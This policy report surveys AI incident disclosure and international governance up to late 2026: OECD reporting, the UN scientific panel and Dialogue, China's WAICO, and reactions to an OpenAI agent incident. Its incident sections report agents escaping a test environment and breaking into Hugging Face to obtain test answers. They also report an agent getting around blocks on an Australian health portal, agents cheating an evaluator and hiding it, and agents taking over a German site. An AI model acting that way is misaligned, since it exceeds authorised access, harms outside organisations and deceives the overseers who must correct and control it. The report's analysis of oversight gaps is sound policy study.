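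A reporting form does not oblige anyone to use it, however. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. These include whether reports go to a regulator or another agency, which events people must report, whether to add a voluntary channel, and how to handle near misses. The OECD's criteria leave these choices to governments. The EU has made some of them in the AI Act and its Code of Practice.

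The OECD tracks events itself through the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which it lists on its *AI Risk & Accountability* pages. The monitor finds and classifies news stories automatically, so it can record an event even if the developer would rather not disclose it. It works well for visible harms, such as voice-cloning fraud or chatbot advice that leads to a lawsuit.

Press coverage is a poor source for events inside a laboratory. Journalists rarely learn that a model tried to disable its monitoring during a test unless the company or an employee tells them. Even then, they seldom have the logs that would show the cause. The number of events in the press also depends on what editors find interesting, so a rise could mean more harm, more coverage or both. A developer's report can supply the missing technical detail, but the developer decides what to include and has reasons to make the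 event look minor. A government that wants to know how often models nearly cause disasters would need developers' reports, and could check press coverage for events the developers left out.

Company reports under the Hiroshima code do not fill this gap. In April 2025, Anthropic answered all the OECD's questions about incidents, mostly with links. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) still recorded "no information found" on the company's framework for reporting serious incidents.

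### Whether the reports are worth having

The strongest point in the scheme's favour is that it requires little effort from companies. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the first version would take three to four hours, depending on what information a company had to hand. A 60-page report surely took longer, but several companies told the OECD that preparing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

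The reports are also public. An official in Nairobi who is buying an AI service can read Microsoft's answers without a confidentiality agreement, which is more than the EU's system offers. Journalists and researchers can also hold a company to its written answers later. In a statement on its *Hiroshima AI Process* page, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, called the first filings a meaningful step towards accountability and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

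One weakness is that companies choose whether to take part. The five large American developers in the first round all ranked in the top six in the study of the White House commitments. The scheme has therefore collected most of its information from companies that were already relatively open.

The companies that answer the questions have also helped write them. Microsoft took part in the task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. The companies' knowledge probably made the questions more practical, but they have little reason to propose questions they would be embarrassed to answer.

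Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports because they say it could penalise honesty and deter companies from filing. This is a reasonable concern, since a company that admits a weakness could score below one that writes something vague. But a company gets little credit for a good report if nobody compares it with a bad one. Independent checking would reduce the disadvantage to honest companies, because vague or false answers would then be risky too. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification, and the OECD could begin by using its existing power to request unpublished evidence for a few answers each year.

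That would still do nothing about companies that never file. The OECD's only penalty is to remove a company from its list, and Meta and xAI have never been on it.

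## 2025 to 2026: the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Chinese developers cannot file reports with the OECD from China, and most of the world's governments had no part in writing the Hiroshima code. The United Nations has 193 member states, including the United States, China and well over a hundred countries that build no frontier models. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, they decided to set up two bodies, neither of which can require a company to disclose anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss it.

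### From the Compact to the founding resolution

Part of the case for a UN forum was that many countries had no place in other forums. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* cites a World Economic Forum count of 118 countries that belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit a report by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI with helping to bring about both the panel and the Dialogue. Their organisation, CAIDP, had suggested an international panel to that body, so they have a stake in this account.

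Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*. "First" is debatable, because UNESCO's 193 members had adopted their Recommendation on AI ethics three years earlier. The Compact went further than the Recommendation in one respect, by leading to two new UN bodies for AI, though neither has a permanent mandate.

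Governments spent most of 2025 negotiating how the two bodies would operate. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that a June draft made explicit that the resolution covers only non-military AI. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which kept that limit, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have requested a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it did so at the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

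The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so if appointed.

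The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources". Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, provided these are public, so an AI company could help fund a panel that assesses its products. The resolution has disclosure rules for the panel's scientists and donors, but none for AI developers. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) listed lack of funding, US–China rivalry and the difficulty of enforcement as three main challenges.

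### The vote on the panel's members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). When the list reached the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

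American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The list of experts included two Americans, the most the rules allow from any country. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to a state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue".

The British representative urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. These procedures matter more for the panel than for most scientific committees, because much of the evidence on frontier models comes from the companies that sell them.

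### What the panel publishes and what it can see

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* in July, just before the first Dialogue. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the panel's 40 experts completed the report in three months. In September the panel added a brief on AI agents, which covered OpenAI's summer incident.

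The General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research" and to produce one policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" report a year. The resolution gives the panel no right to companies' test results, incident logs or models. It may consult outside experts informally, so a company could volunteer unpublished findings. Like Bengio's other report, the panel's report therefore depends mostly on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

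The panel does at least draw attention to the problem. UNRIC's *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the report as finding that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology and that more independent evaluation is necessary. That finding also applies to the panel's own sources. The panel can judge how well a company designed a published test, but it cannot rerun it on a closed model without the company's help.

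Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. In the week of the Dialogue, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published an essay with a title stating that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence" (listed in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

The US government has access to much more information about AI models than the panel does. According to Brookings, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. In May, the American testing institute had also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These arrangements are between the companies and the US government, and they don't entitle UN scientists to the results.

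The panel mainly adds an audience of governments. Its co-chairs can take questions from the whole General Assembly up to twice a year, and it presents its annual report at the Dialogue. A government with no technical staff can ask Bengio directly what a published test result means. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the panel and the International AI Safety Report had identified many of the same risks, which may help governments agree on a list of dangers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent reports, because the two share a leader and presumably much of their source material.

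### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, separately from the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Even 163 countries is nearly twice the number that signed the New Delhi Declaration, although attending a meeting commits a government to less than signing a text.

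The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four themes of the discussions: AI's opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. According to Hickok and colleagues, he also announced a child safety pledge, a capacity-building network, a global fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. Judging by their names, none of these initiatives is about disclosing the dangers of frontier models.

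Brookings reports that in the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The groups pressing hardest for safety therefore had no votes at the UN. A government that cannot afford computing power for its universities may reasonably care more about getting it than about a laboratory's test results.

The frontier companies were also in Geneva that week for a new commission, which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, convened on 8 July. Its members include several heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Cohere. Its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The companies were evidently willing to work with a UN agency on internet access, where they also stand to gain customers.

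### What the co-chairs reported

The Dialogue doesn't negotiate a declaration. Its two co-chairs write a summary instead, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia released theirs, 18 pages long, on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
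2. Countries remain divided by infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to narrow the gaps.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

These four areas do not include transparency, incident reporting and accountability, nor do they include the safety of frontier models. The founding resolution had listed "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" among the Dialogue's subjects, along with safe and trustworthy systems. After the two-day Dialogue and months of consultations, the co-chairs evidently did not see enough agreement on either subject to make it a separate area of convergence.

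Costa Rica suggested that countries reach "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries would share terminology, use comparable risk categories and make their incident reporting systems work together. Later they might recognise one another's tests and audits. Like the OECD's reporting criteria, this would make records from different countries easier to combine, but it would not produce incident reports in countries that do not already require them.

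Delegations also agreed less on human rights than the third area suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements that delegations made in Geneva. It finds explicit references to human rights law from the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. It also finds very little on which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The only recurring theme was universal access to the technology, which the scholars thought could lead to commitments.

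### The co-leads' account

Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI. In September, they proposed next steps in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, developers to publish their safety protocols, and someone to monitor and report incidents that arise after deployment.

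These demands go well beyond the four areas of convergence. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora's article is better evidence of what two well-placed participants want than of what 163 delegations accepted, although they say that Geneva "handed us the roadmap". Their incident rule also applies only from deployment, so it would miss an agent that escapes from a laboratory before its release, which is how the worst incident of that summer began.

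The co-leads then list steps that the UN could take at once. The first is a formal channel from the scientific panel into the Dialogue's negotiations, since scientists and diplomats now work separately. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, but no rule obliges negotiators to respond. The second is a common baseline for safety, drawn from existing texts such as the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. That would save time and give smaller countries a starting point for national rules. However, all three texts are voluntary, so a government would still have to make the baseline binding. The co-leads also ask for a trust fund to pay for participants from poorer countries, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel.

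### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue closed, China launched its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping had promoted it at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year.

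WAICO is a Shanghai-based intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia among the founders. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards. At that point the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. The United States is not a member, and participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country had signed.

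The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to cooperate on innovation and help countries build their own AI capability. Alongside the launch, China offered 5,000 training places to developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, lists this offer among the conference's outcomes.

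None of these stated functions involves developers or governments disclosing test results or incidents. The agreement itself could still contain such a clause, but it would be surprising for China not to publicize a duty to open its laboratories to 36 other governments. Some participants in the Brookings discussion called the launch more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. They suggested that China had so far helped other countries build capacity more through open model releases than through diplomacy. An open release does not tell users what the developer found in its own testing.

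### Two orders in one summer

Three weeks earlier, on 25 and 26 June, the United States had hosted the second Pax Silica summit in Washington. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, based on a non-binding declaration of December 2025. Ten new partners joined at the summit, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

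| | Global Dialogue | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | UN General Assembly | China | United States |
| Members | Open to all 193 UN members | 29 founders, then eight more | 24 signatories |
| Main offer | A seat in the discussion | Training and help with capacity | Secure supply chains |
| Duty to disclose a model's dangers | None | None announced | None announced |

Pax Silica's plan for sharing information covers only goods. Its first project would record where shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals come from so that they can pass through ports faster, starting with a pilot in Panama. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories instead wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to the Brookings participants.

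The United States was therefore offering access to its supply chains and models, and China was offering training and open models. Neither asked its partners to support disclosure rules, and a country that depends on one of them for AI has a reason not to push for such rules. Some countries avoided choosing between them. Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month, and El Salvador joined Pax Silica just before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue.

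China did not treat WAICO as a replacement for the UN. It had voted for the scientific panel, and Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai. The United States had voted against the panel. If both countries keep these positions, China may have more influence over what the UN bodies discuss, while most of the companies with information to disclose remain in the United States, which objects to those bodies.

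### Legitimacy and weak texts

Supporters of the UN process argue that rules have more legitimacy when every country affected by them can help write them, a view that CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* attributes to many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue. The first year gives this view some support. Costa Rica has no frontier developer and was not among the ten countries that discussed testing at Bletchley. In Geneva, its minister co-led the discussion of safety, and its delegation made a concrete proposal on incident reporting. Several participants in the Brookings discussion thought Geneva was the first genuine opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance.

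Chatham House warned that holding the meetings in Geneva and New York could create cost and visa barriers to attendance, and the co-leads' request for a trust fund suggests that the problem persists.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the same inclusiveness as the UN's greatest difficulty, because so many countries struggle to move beyond the lowest common denominator. Uruguay, for example, endorsed human rights law in its own statement in Geneva. But the Group of 77 and China, for which Uruguay had spoken at the vote in February, left human rights out of its joint statement there.

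But smaller groups have not done much better at creating binding duties. The 27 countries that promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds dropped the subject, and both the OECD and the G7 chose voluntary texts. Size cannot fully explain weak texts, since groups of ten or 30 governments produce them too. The EU, which did create binding duties, differs from all these groups in having a legislature and a regulator.

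The UN does not always need consensus, and the General Assembly appointed the panel by majority vote over American objections. That was enough to create a committee of scientists, but a vote cannot force American developers to open their laboratories. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) makes a similar point about the United States and China, since neither has shown much willingness to let an international body into its laboratories. The UN can wait for a text that both countries accept, which will probably require little of developers, or it can outvote one of them and proceed without its cooperation.

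The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Unlike their predecessors, the co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Member states may also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

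## July to September 2026: how the OpenAI agent incident was disclosed

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This happened four days after the UN's first Global Dialogue ended and three weeks before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had also gained access to a government health statistics database. None of the arrangements built since 2023 had faced a case like this, in which one company's system harmed outsiders in more than one country.

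### From the break-in to the first account

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the agents tried to obtain the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. They copied private datasets, source code and login credentials. In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

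The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the UN panel, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents write a file to an outside platform, the earliest case OpenAI has confirmed | Not known |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gains access to non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Not known |
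| 5 July | OpenAI staff notice unusual activity in an internal system and open a security incident | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents they were | The public and law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
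| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents had used accounts on four other services | The public |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Services Australia |
| 21 September | The UN scientific panel publishes its brief on the July incident | The public |
| 23 September | Australia's prime minister discloses the June access | The public |

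OpenAI published one day after it connected its agents to the breach, which is fast, but it made that connection a week after the break-in ended, and partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. Its investigation began two days later, when agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, triggered an alert. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

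Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. A victim in that position can report a crime but can't tell a regulator which developer to question. Identifying the developer therefore depended on OpenAI noticing its role and disclosing it.

OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert, but the statement left out that Hugging Face had already gone public. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters investigation of 24 July, whose headline reported sources saying that OpenAI did not notice the activity for a week. The dates OpenAI later published are consistent with this account.

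The security incident of 5 July is harder to explain. OpenAI rebuilt the internal system within hours, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. It is unclear whether the staff involved understood on 5 July that agents had caused the incident. OpenAI now says it wants its response process to "capture early signals like those OpenAI saw in this incident".

### What came out afterwards

On 28 July, OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. It also clarified that the "pre-release model" in its first statement was a research prototype with no planned release. The company had called its first findings preliminary, so changes were to be expected, and it deserves some credit for publishing them while the review was still under way.

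More cases emerged in September. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had taken over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages there, and that OpenAI acknowledged failures of transparency. The earlier incident involving RubyGems, the software distribution service, was also reported, followed by the access to the Australian portal.

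Entries in the OECD's monitor are only as accurate as the press coverage they are based on. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that no customer data was stolen, but OpenAI's technical report describes an agent downloading a large private file from a user's account. Journalists could not have known this in July, and a reader who relied on the monitor would have misunderstood the harm.

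Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed there had been no malicious intent but wanted much more disclosure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he called for the release of details the whole industry could study. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI added only seven bullet points that day and promised a fuller account within weeks.

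OpenAI's technical report was that fuller account, and it is unusually detailed. Its chronology starts in April and includes events that embarrass the company. OpenAI still withheld the name of one affected organisation.

OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved, and said both would publish their terms of engagement and their findings. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was short and limited to specific questions, as METR itself had made clear. No independent party was therefore examining every cause of the failure, including management decisions.

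### The email to Australia

The Australian access began when an OpenAI research team gave an internal model the ordinary task of looking up public spending on medicines. The portal blocked the agent several times, but the agent found a way around the blocks. Services Australia also told the government that the agent had written files to an internal server.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Marles and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, were much angrier about the notification, which came 84 days after the event as an email to a public mailbox.

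*Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it notified officials after discovering the activity. *'Expressed my disappointment'* (Fortune, 2026), an Associated Press story, says the company waited nearly three months. Both accounts can be fully right only if OpenAI discovered the access in June, but the date of discovery is not known. If its staff found the access only in early September, while reviewing old records, the delay was mainly a failure of monitoring. If they knew in July, they chose not to tell a government that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems.

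The message also moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia took five days to pass it to the national cyber security centre, and the responsible minister heard about it at the end of that week. A duty to report would not have fixed this by itself, because the sender also has to know which inbox to use and someone has to monitor it.

### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research for its first thematic brief. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions for it, all of which had come together that summer: a misaligned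 goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

The most useful finding for disclosure, given on the panel's page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Hugging Face, the German site and Services Australia each saw one part of what OpenAI's agents were doing. The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such problems, but makes no recommendations.

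*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined company liability. It also criticises the panel as opaque. The first objection is only partly fair, given what the panel said about basic cybersecurity. But the panel's brief explains at length why a model misbehaved, recommends nothing, and leaves others to decide who should answer for it.

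### Which arrangements required a report

For the Hugging Face breach, only the EU and California had rules that could have put a deadline on OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Was a report due? | To whom, and by when | Was one made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, though lawyers disagree | AI Office, within 5 days under the Code | Reportedly yes; date not public |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear | State emergency services office, within 15 days | Not known |
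| OECD reporting framework | No | None | OECD's monitor used press coverage |
| Seoul commitments | No specific duty | Home government "as appropriate", no deadline | Private report not known |
| Network of safety institutes | No | None | Not known |
| UN scientific panel | No | None | Panel used published accounts |

OpenAI had signed the Code, and it linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so any report was due by 25 July. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company filed one. Hennis works for a training firm and is the only source for this claim, so the claim needs some caution.

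The Act excludes pre-release research, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The incident involved both a research model and GPT-5.6, a commercial product, and GPT-5.6's involvement strengthens the case for a duty to report. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply to a system it never meant to sell.

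California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident might meet that definition, since the UN panel found that agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file a report. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so the absence of a known report is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't file one.

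OpenAI may have privately told the American safety institute about the incident, but the institute would have had no duty to pass this on to Australia or other members of the network.

### Investigations and penalties

The EU's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the most formal step so far. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the AI Office's requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Because the requests cover the companies' practices as well as one event, the answers could matter for other models too.

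Albanese set up a taskforce to examine whether Australia's existing processes suit such incidents, and referred the case to a parliamentary committee. The government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police.

In the United States, Hugging Face had reported the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) mentions FBI involvement. When OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two other laboratories and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. As of early December 2026, no authority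 was known to have penalised OpenAI.

### Broken rules and missing rules

OpenAI's failure to formally report the RubyGems incident is the clearest candidate for a broken rule. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. It also describes the incident as recently discovered. The agents acted in May, but if OpenAI learned of the incident only after 2 August, its duty to report would have arisen after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

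Until the legal advice is in, the Australian case looks more like a missing rule. None of the six arrangements clearly obliged OpenAI to tell a government outside the EU that an agent had entered that government's systems. The notification was still poor because OpenAI sent it to a public mailbox, and a company that can regularly brief a board committee can find a better address. OpenAI's new incident plan specifies who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline.

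The EU's Code also gives developers that monitor their agents badly more time to report, because the deadline is counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. A duty to report containment failures, even those with no known victim, would set an earlier deadline. With a five-day limit counted from the security incident of 5 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognised that agents were the cause and the recipient had acted on it within hours.

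## September to December 2026: new declarations and the US–China incident channel

In the seven weeks after 21 September 2026, governments responded to the OpenAI incident with two declarations, a Security Council meeting and an agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. Neither declaration is binding. The second is weaker than the first on several subjects that both cover, although nine companies signed it.

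### The Call for Control, 21 September

Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued the first declaration two months after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" but does not name a company. Anthony Albanese, one of the leaders who issued it, disclosed the access to Australia's Medicare portal two days later.

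The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
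3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The word "mandatory" is stronger than anything in the summit declarations, but the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise to pass laws requiring testing. Without such laws, a company can make testing compulsory for its own staff and drop the rule a year later, as several did with parts of their safety frameworks.

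The second request would have helped Australia. Suppose OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to one government in July, with technical details of how its agents worked, and that government had passed the report on. Services Australia could have searched its records for the same signs weeks before OpenAI's email reached the agency's public mailbox. But the leaders did not define a serious incident or choose anyone to receive the reports, so officials would still have to design the system.

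The third request revives the idea of shared thresholds, which governments had dropped after Seoul. If the kind of institution the leaders describe had existed, OpenAI's finding that Astra met the company's Critical threshold might have led to an emergency meeting of governments. But states would first have to agree on the threshold, and someone would have to tell them that a model had crossed it.

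Eleven of the first 20 countries were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and the text remained open to more.

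The first list of endorsers covered a wide spread of regions but did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea or France. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Of the countries in Stanford HAI's February count of notable models, only Canada had endorsed the Call, and it accounted for one model out of 89. Most of the endorsers would therefore be asking other countries' companies for information.

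### The Security Council, 23 September

The Security Council took up AI two days later, under a French presidency. Executives and scientists presented their own proposals for international oversight to the Council. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) gives the French foreign minister's account of an unprecedented series of events there. The Council had held its first debate on AI in July 2023, chaired by the United Kingdom.

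Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can adopt decisions that every UN member must carry out. In principle it could order states to make their developers report serious incidents. That would take nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom). The first endorsers of the Call for Control included three of the ten elected members (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) but none of the permanent members.

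The permanent members had also split over the UN's scientific panel, which China and Russia supported and the United States opposed. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so a binding duty to disclose would need both countries' consent. The American position on the panel suggests that this consent would be hard to get.

### The United States and China, 25 September

Two days after the Council met, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The agreement involves only two governments, but their companies build most of the world's notable models.

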